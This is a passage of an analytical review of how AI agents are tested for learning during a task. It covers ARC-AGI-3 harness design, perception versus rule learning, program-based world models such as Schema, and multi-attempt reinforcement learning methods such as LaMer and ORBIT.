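OpenAI had already explained why the harness matters so much. When its researchers looked into Sol's low score in July, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 frames. The human baseline for one level of a public game is around 50 actions, so an agent could lose the record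 of its first experiments before finishing a level.

OpenAI then retained the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. Together, these changes nearly tripled Sol's score on the 25 public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. The 7.8% score is for the semi-private games, so it is not the baseline for the 38.3%. OpenAI gives no separate score for either change.

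The comparison resembles a no-memory control, and the large gap is good evidence that Sol and Astra relied on what they worked out during play.

The lost information may not all have been about the rules. A model that loses its plan halfway through a maze will also waste actions, even if it has been given every rule. Running the told-rule control in both harnesses would separate the two causes. Any gap that remained between the harnesses would come from lost plans and positions, and the rest of the original gap would come from losing what the model had learned about the rules.

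The bottom row of the table is puzzling because the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should have been little or no private reasoning to keep. Compaction, or a fuller record of earlier moves, may account for most of the gain. The model could also have reasoned in its visible replies. In the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with "none" as with "low", perhaps because a model that cannot think privately writes more of its conclusions into the notes that the harness carries forward.

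OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from Sol's results. OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A harness that discards an agent's conclusions makes it needlessly hard to test whether the agent can learn, but the Standard harness is more informative for testing whether the model can decide for itself what is worth remembering.

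Other harnesses supply more than memory. The software vendor Agno reports 96.42% on the public games for Gemini 3.7 Flash when it started with material from GPT-5.6. Such an agent may be following a strategy that another model worked out, so its score is weak evidence of what it learned itself. In the foundation's own early tests, a harness that Duke University researchers built with a few public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that help designed for particular games does not carry over to new ones.

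### Seeing the game or learning it

The official harness sends each frame as rows of numbers, in text, that stand for colours. A model might fail because it cannot see shapes in the numbers, rather than because it cannot learn. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that "perception, not planning" is the main limit on scores.

Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20 under four conditions. With the numbers alone, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 12 with a picture and a description of the layout. When it could also write programs, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person. The effect is large, but it comes from one trial on one level.

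In a second comparison, the model failed a harder level when given only screenshots, but solved it in 6 actions when also told what each object was and how the game worked. Banwait takes this as evidence that the model could already plan and had failed to perceive. But the briefing included the rules, so this comparison is a told-rule control and cannot show whether the model had failed to see the objects or had failed to learn what they did.

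The wider argument has the same problem. Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, runs an open model on a single graphics processor and plays by writing short programs. In one full run on the public games, it lost 40.6 points out of 100, and Banwait attributes 72% of the loss to "perceptual misinduction", a wrong belief about what an object is or does. That percentage is the share of lost points that came from levels the agent never completed. A wrong belief about what an object does is also a failure to learn a rule, regardless of what the agent saw.

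Sarbloh includes a program that lists the objects in each frame, their spatial relations and guesses about their roles. If perception were the main limit, this program should make a big difference. The agent scored 59.4% on the public games without it and 63.5% with it, but these are single runs, so the 4-point difference could be due to chance. The agent's score on the hidden competition games rose from 10.98 to 16.53 when Banwait added the full program, but the same version also changed the agent's memory.

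ARC Prize uses the Duke result to argue the opposite. Opus 4.6 could reach 97.1% with frames in the existing format, so the foundation concludes that the format does not hold models back. But the Duke harness let the model write code to process its record, and that code could have found the shapes for it. Neither side has tested perception separately from other possible causes. A cleaner test would present each level both as numbers and as pictures, and run each version with the rules stated and with the rules hidden. If a model that knew the rules failed with numbers but succeeded with pictures, perception would be the cause.

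Poor perception probably doesn't explain the points that Astra, the strongest model, lost in the Standard harness. Its score rose from 62.7% to nearly 100% when the harness kept more of its history, and ARC Prize describes no change in how it presented the frames. Weaker models may still have trouble reading the grid.

### Writing the rules as a program

A model's notes are hard to check, as the audit shows. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had the agent write its theory of the game as a program instead. The program takes the current frame and an action and predicts the next frame. Their harness, also called Schema, works in four steps:

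1. The language model writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every move so far and lists the cases in which the program's prediction was wrong.
3. The agent searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal or tests an uncertain rule. This uses up no real moves.
4. The harness carries out the plan and stops at the first result that differs from the prediction.

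The weights stay fixed throughout. The language model proposes the rules and decides what to investigate, whereas in EvoBelief ordinary code extracted the rules. The program also makes the agent's theory testable. A wrong belief like Opus's about the click in ka59 would show up as a failed prediction once the agent made a move for which the wrong and correct theories gave different predictions.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games and compared it with the same models running in Claude Code or Codex, which also let the models run code and keep notes.

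| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

With Fable 5, Schema completed all 25 games, each in fewer actions than the human baseline. Because these games are public, the scores can't be compared with Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private ones. Comparing the two columns within each row is more informative, since both use the same model and games.

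The researchers also ran Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games, removing one part of the system at a time. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the check against past moves, 59.2% without the search for plans, 58.8% with notes in place of the program, and 52.4% when the agent carried on after a wrong prediction.

Stopping at the first wrong prediction therefore mattered most. On one level of ls20, the player can use each refuelling station only once. The agent without this safeguard assumed that it could reuse them. It had the evidence it needed to correct this belief, but it continued for 42 actions after the first sign that it was wrong and ran out of energy.

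The score depends on planning as well as learning, as the version without planning shows. When that version reached the fifth level of ls20, its program correctly predicted all 252 moves made so far. It then took 233 actions to complete the level, compared with 65 for the full system. Someone judging only by the score for that level would conclude that it had learned far less about the game, despite its correct predictions.

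Schema also did well in MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. This makes it less likely that its design suits only ARC-AGI-3 games. Using GPT-6 Astra, Schema learned after about 2,600 actions that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-step route through a new room, and every step went as predicted. Sliding on ice is a common rule in video games, so Astra may have recognised it quickly. Even so, the route shows that the agent kept the rule and could apply it to a new layout.

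### Practice on similar games

Developers may have trained their models on large numbers of games like these. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests they did the same, perhaps unintentionally, with the earlier ARC puzzles. The private games would still be new to the model, but it could already have a practised way of exploring them: press each key once, find the object that moves, look for a bar that shrinks, and match similar shapes. This concern is reasonable given the evidence of leakage from Gemini 3, and because anyone can make games that imitate the public ones.

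No public evidence settles whether OpenAI or Anthropic did this. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ended before the benchmark's release score at most 30% in the basic harness. Later models could have had more exposure to the format, but they are also more capable, so the date alone is weak evidence of practice. Astra's score of 96.7% with no reasoning effort set also fits the practice explanation, since a well-practised routine should need little deliberation. It could equally mean that the games are easy for a strong model with a good memory.

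Sarbloh gives some idea of how far general habits can take an agent. Banwait drew on general game design and work on two of the public games to write rules for guessing an object's role from a single frame. One rule was that a long bar at the edge counts the remaining moves. On the other 23 public games, the rules identified the player's character in 6 of 14 keyboard games and the move counter in 10 of 20 games. They predicted the effects of the keys fully correctly in only 1 of 16. A developer's training could produce much better habits, but the results suggest that conventions help an agent find objects more than they help it predict what the keys do, which it has to learn by trying them.

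Exploration without much understanding can also earn points. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition used a small image network to predict which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. That is higher than any frontier model's score at launch, although the frontier models were tested on different games.

If OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, Astra would still have to learn the layout and rules of each new game from experience. Training would supply its method of exploring, much as it did for Duan and colleagues' network in new mazes. The semi-private scores are therefore good evidence that Astra learns the rules of individual games, whether or not it had such training. They are weaker evidence that it would learn as well in an environment that calls for a different method of exploring.

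Results from other benchmarks make it less likely that frontier agents rely on a narrow skill specific to ARC. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, consists of text games in which the player sees short strings of letters, numbers and symbols and must discover the rules and the goal. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort in a basic harness, and all 21 with Schema. Frontier models also improved in the text games of Learn2Play and learned the hidden tools of ScrambleToolBench. However, all of these are turn-based puzzles, so a general habit of systematic testing could help in every one.

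Several tests would distinguish practised exploration from a broader ability to learn. The simplest is to show the agent only the first frame of a private game and ask what each control does and how to win. If the agent is usually right, the private games follow patterns it already knows, and its efficiency comes partly from recall.

A tester could also build pairs of games that differ only in whether they follow the usual conventions. The shrinking bar might count the remaining moves in the conventional version and measure the distance to the goal in the other. The unconventional version might also make the object that looks like the player's character part of the scenery. People expect games to follow conventions too, so the tester would compare how many extra actions people and agents need in the unconventional version. If Astra needed many more extra actions than people do, its low action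 counts on ARC-AGI-3 would be due in large part to familiar conventions.

It would also be useful to add chance to the games. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, so one observation is enough to establish what an action did in a given situation. An agent that had practised only on such games might treat a single result as proof. If a key worked only 80% of the time, that agent would draw wrong conclusions, while one with a more general way of weighing evidence would test the key again.

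The developers could provide the most direct evidence by training one copy of a model on thousands of generated grid games and another on unrelated tasks, then testing both on the private games and in a very different kind of environment. If the first copy did better only on the private games, that would suggest a practised skill. If it also learned faster in the other environment, the training would have improved its ability to learn more generally.

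## Running the same tests before and after training

After pre-training, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, which can change how the agent responds to experience. A tester with copies of the model from before and after this stage can measure the change by giving both the same test, in the same harness, on tasks that the reinforcement learning did not include. Both copies had the same pre-training, so any difference comes from the later stage, though that stage may only have made old knowledge easier to use.

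### Three ways the learning curve can change

The tester fits a straight line to each copy's scores. For attempt $t$, the line gives

$$y_t = a + b\,(t-1)$$

The slope $b$ is the Learning Slope from Learn2Play Bench, and the intercept $a$ is the score on the first attempt. The scores below are invented.

| Copy of the model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
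| Before training | 20 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| After: better starting strategy | 50 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| After: faster improvement | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| After: more stubborn | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Only a steeper slope across attempts suggests that the agent has become better at learning. Both copies reach 60 on the third attempt, so that result alone would not show whether a copy started better or improved faster.

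The flat curve in the last row could mean that the agent is repeating an old strategy or that the remaining tasks are too hard for it. The tester can check which by repeating the comparison with a changed rule or a reversed reward. If the trained copy now scores below the untrained one and stays there, training made it more likely to stick with an old strategy. This happened to the agents that kept calling old tool names after training on recorded attempts.

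It also helps to test a third copy of the model, trained on the same tasks but with a separate reward for each attempt. Almost any training on games raises scores, for instance by teaching the model to write its moves in the right format. The third copy shows how much of a gain comes from these general effects of training.

### Learning without exploring

*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025), an early study, shows why the kind of reward matters. Rentschler and Roberts trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, using recorded attempts by a conventional algorithm on 250 maps. They shuffled the attempts so the model could not just copy a pattern of rising scores, as critics suspected in the dispute over algorithm distillation. They then froze the weights and tested the model on 50 new maps whose layouts it could not see. Its success rate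 rose from 10% to 90% within about 30 attempts.

Part of that rise came from how the harness chose moves, not from learning. It chose them at random at first and gradually gave the model control over the first 20 attempts. Random moves often end in a hole, so even an agent with no memory would have scored higher as those moves became rarer. Running the same schedule with the record erased would measure this effect. Rentschler and Roberts also show no curve for Llama before training in their preprint, so we can't tell how much of the slope the training added.

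In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers changed the map after 30 attempts without telling the agent. Its success rate dropped, then recovered almost to its earlier level over the next 30 attempts. By then the model was choosing all its own moves, unless the harness resumed the random ones, so the recovery is good evidence that it learned the new map. However, the training data also switched maps every 20 to 40 attempts, so the model had practised recovering from such changes.

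Most failures came from too little exploration. The agent avoided holes but walked in loops until it ran out of steps. Without the random moves at the start, it settled into poor routes. Rentschler and Roberts suggested crediting a move for success in later attempts, which would reward exploration even when the current attempt fails.

### A reward that covers several attempts

LaMer, the training method of Jiang and colleagues, does this for a language model, following the earlier work on recurrent networks. The credit for the opening of a first attempt includes the rewards from later attempts, reduced by a factor $\gamma$ for each attempt in between. If three attempts earn $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, the credit is

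$$G = g_1 + \gamma\,g_2 + \gamma^2 g_3$$

The default value of $\gamma$ was 0.6. A fixed plan that solves half of all puzzles on the first attempt and never solves the rest would earn 0.5 on average. An agent that spends its first attempt exploring and always wins on the second would earn 0.6, so training favours exploration. If $\gamma$ were 0.3, the exploring agent would earn only 0.3, and training would favour the fixed plan.

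Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Minesweeper, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares) and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The agent had up to three attempts at each task and stopped when it succeeded. After a failure, it wrote a reflection, which stayed in its input with the transcript. They trained the comparison model on the same number of attempts with GiGPO, the strongest of the four ordinary reinforcement learning methods they tried. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved within one, two and three attempts.

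| Task | Attempts allowed | Before training | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1 | 6.8 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| | 2 | 9.8 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| | 3 | 12.9 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 1 | 4.5 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| | 2 | 6.6 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| | 3 | 8.6 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 1 | 1.4 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| | 2 | 2.1 | 74.6 | 84.4 |
| | 3 | 2.3 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

Both kinds of training greatly raised the first-attempt score, so a better starting strategy accounts for much of the total gain. They differed in the later attempts. LaMer solved 40% of the Minesweeper boards it had failed at first on its second attempt, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. LaMer also had a lower first-attempt score than the ordinary model in Minesweeper and Webshop, as expected if it used that attempt partly to explore.

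But these scores are cumulative, so they can rise without any learning. If LaMer had a 44.1% chance of solving every Minesweeper board, three independent tries would solve 83% of them, which is more than LaMer actually solved. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary training made the agent play nearly the same way each time, while LaMer kept more variety. An agent that varies its play gains more from retries, even if it ignores its record of earlier tries. The model with ordinary training also kept no such record, so testing both models with and without one would separate the effect of training from the effect of memory.

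In Sokoban, agents whose record contained only their reflections solved 56.4% of puzzles within three attempts, compared with 34.8% for agents whose record contained only the transcripts. This suggests that the reflections helped, but each agent had also trained with its own kind of record, so the training may explain part of the difference.

### Five training games and two new ones

ORBIT is a similar training method with a better control. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed hidden odds. The reward was the number of wins over a whole run, so a late win counted as much as an early one. The agent kept the full transcript and had no separate step for writing reflections.

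The test used two other games, with 256 versions of each and three attempts per version. In Maze, the agent sees only the four adjacent squares and has nine steps to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. The maze or code stays the same across the three attempts. The ordinary model trained on the same five games, with a reward for winning a single attempt. These are the success rates on the third attempt only.

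| Version of Qwen3-8B | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary training | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

Lin and colleagues tested both models on two games that were not part of ORBIT's training. They report that ORBIT's success rate rose with every attempt in both games, while the ordinary model's soon levelled off or fell.

ORBIT's win rate in Mastermind confirms that it used its record of earlier attempts. Of the 120 possible codes, a player with no memory of earlier attempts can win against only one with the first guess. A wrong guess produces one of eight responses, so the second guess can win against at most eight more codes. Some responses leave only two, three or six codes, which limits the third guess to 48 more. Even a perfect player without a record would therefore win at most 57 times in 120, or 47.5%. ORBIT won 59%, more than three standard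 errors above that limit, but still fell well short of an ideal learner, which could identify the code from the first six guesses and always win the third attempt.

In Maze, ORBIT also explored more after failing. On the second attempt it reached an average of 4.69 squares it had not visited before, compared with 1.64 for the untrained model. But the ordinary model reached 4.11, so most of this increase did not depend on rewarding several attempts together. In one published example, ORBIT summarised its two failed routes before choosing a third. Lin and colleagues emphasise that they never asked it to reflect, but they did instruct it to use information from earlier attempts.

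Larger models gained more. Among models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the third-attempt score rose most with size, while the first-attempt score rose little and sometimes fell. The largest model matched the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) across the two games. To compare sizes, the researchers used the version from each training run that scored highest on the third attempt in these same test games, which probably inflates the scores.

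### How new the test games are

All of these games were familiar to the models before reinforcement learning began. Minesweeper and Sokoban are decades old, and guides to both are easy to find online. Researchers have published strategies for Mastermind since the 1970s, and maze-solving is a standard programming exercise. The prompts also named the games and explained the rules. "Unseen" here means only that the game was not used in reinforcement learning, and the agent just had to discover a particular code or map. Even with the rules in the prompt, Qwen3-4B solved fewer than 5% of Minesweeper boards on its first attempt.

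The training games can also resemble the test games. In both Wordle, a training game, and Mastermind, a test game, the player has to find a hidden sequence. Wordle marks each letter of a guess as correct, misplaced or absent, while Mastermind gives only the number of correct digits and the number of misplaced ones. A routine for narrowing down the possibilities in one would help in the other. No training game resembles Maze as closely, and ORBIT's lead over ordinary training was smaller there, at 10 points compared with 38 in Mastermind. The 10-point lead is only a little over twice its standard error, which doesn't include any variation between training runs.

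Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of task from ALFWorld, the set of household tasks described earlier, and tested on two others. On cooling an object, LaMer succeeded in 81.0% of tasks, ordinary training in 58.1% and the untrained model in 42.8%. On placing two objects, the rates were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. However, the cooling task is much like the heating task used in training. The researchers also give only one score per kind of task, so these results don't show whether LaMer started better or improved faster.

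LaMer was also tested on harder versions of the training games, with more boxes in Sokoban and more mines in Minesweeper. It stayed 10 points ahead of ordinary training at the hardest Sokoban level and 5 points ahead at the hardest Minesweeper level. These tests show that the skill carries over to harder versions, but the rules were the same as in training.

### Decisive or stubborn

The game of chests, keys and hammers is the easiest place to measure whether training makes an agent stubborn, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues knew both what their models predicted and the best move. Before reinforcement learning, the models' choices closely followed the ideal Bayesian beliefs. The researchers then trained the same models with a reward for leaving the room and measured the probability of choosing the hammer at the same points in the game.

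| Share of locks that have changed | Failures of the key | Ideal belief that the lock has changed | Hammer, before | Hammer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Training moved the models towards the better tool in every row, which is the hammer where the belief is above the 44% threshold and the key where it is below. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that training made the models decisive rather than stubborn. It might have made them more stubborn because the key works most of the time and so earns most of the rewards.

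The reward explains why. Suppose that one move is left, the belief is $\pi$, and the agent picks the hammer with probability $s$. Its chance of winning is

$$s\,\pi + (1-s)\times 0.8\,(1-\pi)$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the best strategy is to always pick the hammer or always pick the key. After two failures on a reliable lock, a model that picks the hammer 56% of the time wins 47% of games. At 77% it wins 52%, and at 100% it would win 57%. A model trained to win therefore stops matching how often it picks each tool to its beliefs, even if those beliefs remain accurate.

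Training lowered the hammer's share after one failure on the reliable lock from 22% to 10%, so a tester who stopped there might call the trained model stubborn. After two failures, the same tester would call it more responsive. Testers can judge stubbornness only by comparing the model with an ideal learner given the same evidence, as in the reversal tests.

Training did strengthen the old habit when the models had rarely seen the switch to the hammer. The researchers made new datasets in which this switch was steadily rarer among decisions made after two failures. When it occurred in 1 in 23 of those decisions, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups. When it occurred in at most 1 in 232, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs, and training reduced the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

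This follows from how the training works. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the training reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If no attempt wins with the hammer, the model learns nothing about the hammer from that group. The researchers could predict the outcome by counting the groups in which at least one attempt would win with it. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which none of the 90 runs had found.

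A run usually learned to switch tools for all nine tested pairs of obstacle and tool, or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, but its probability of doing so still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned something like "when the usual tool fails, try the other one" and applied it everywhere. That is a transferable skill, but every pair in this world has the same structure, and pre-training had already included examples of changed locks.

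The models were also tiny. Most had 10.7 million parameters, the largest had 85 million, and their language had only 108 words and symbols. Real agents choose among more than two tools, and their failures have many more possible causes. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did a preliminary test of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pre-training, and found that later training made it switch more after a failure. The model could not yet play whole games reliably, so they could not repeat the main experiment with it.

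### Which decision rule the reward produces

Training can also change how far ahead an agent looks when it gathers information. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) built a task where the agent has to identify a hidden target. Before it answers, it can consult several tools, each with a known reliability and cost. As in the chest game, the researchers could calculate the best decision at every point.

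They compared the trained agents with several decision rules that interpret evidence in the same way but choose actions differently. Under the optimal rule, an agent plans several calls ahead. Under a short-sighted rule, called *knowledge gradient*, it makes a call only if that one call is worth its cost. Suppose that an agent is 75% sure of one of two answers, and a cheap tool is right 70% of the time. One contrary result would lower its confidence to 56%, which wouldn't change its answer, so an agent following the short-sighted rule answers immediately. Two contrary results would change the answer, and an agent prepared to make a second call would be right 80.5% of the time.

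Wu and colleagues trained small transformers with different rewards and tested them in situations where the optimal rule and a short-sighted rule lead to different choices. Agents rewarded only for the final result made choices closest to the optimal rule, while those rewarded for the immediate progress from each call were closest to the short-sighted rule. As the researchers gradually gave each call more credit for later progress, the agents shifted from the short-sighted rule to the optimal one. Tests of the agents' internal activity suggested that they tracked the evidence about equally well under every reward, so the reward seems to have changed mainly how they used that evidence.

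The researchers found the same contrast in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pre-trained language model that read about the tools in ordinary sentences. Rewording the descriptions lowered its scores only modestly. Shuffling them made its scores collapse, and its choices no longer resembled either rule. This control shows that the model used the content of the descriptions and had not just memorised a sequence of calls. It does not show that the model can learn what a tool does from experience, because accurate descriptions had always supplied that information. The model learned only the hidden target during the task.

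### A learning procedure or a set of habits

ORBIT's score in Mastermind shows that the trained agents do learn during a task. But most of what training added looks like habits of exploration, such as trying a different route after a failure or using an early attempt to gather information. These habits carried over to new games, including Maze, which wasn't closely related to any training game, so they are broader than a memorised strategy for one game. However, none of the held-out tests required a method of exploration that conflicts with these habits.

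A general learning procedure would also have to recognise when such a habit is wrong. In Maze, a route that has failed once will always fail, so trying another makes sense. On slippery ice, a good route may fail by chance, and an agent that changes routes after every failure will abandon it, just as win-stay, lose-shift abandons a good slot machine after one loss.

A tester could build fixed and slippery mazes with the same layouts and instructions, and run the agent in both before and after ORBIT-style training. The runs would need to be long enough for an ideal learner to tell bad luck from a bad route. If training raised the slope in the fixed mazes and lowered it in the slippery ones, it would have taught the agent a habit that suits fixed mazes. If the slope rose in both, and the slippery mazes were unlike anything in training, that would be much better evidence of a general ability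 to learn.
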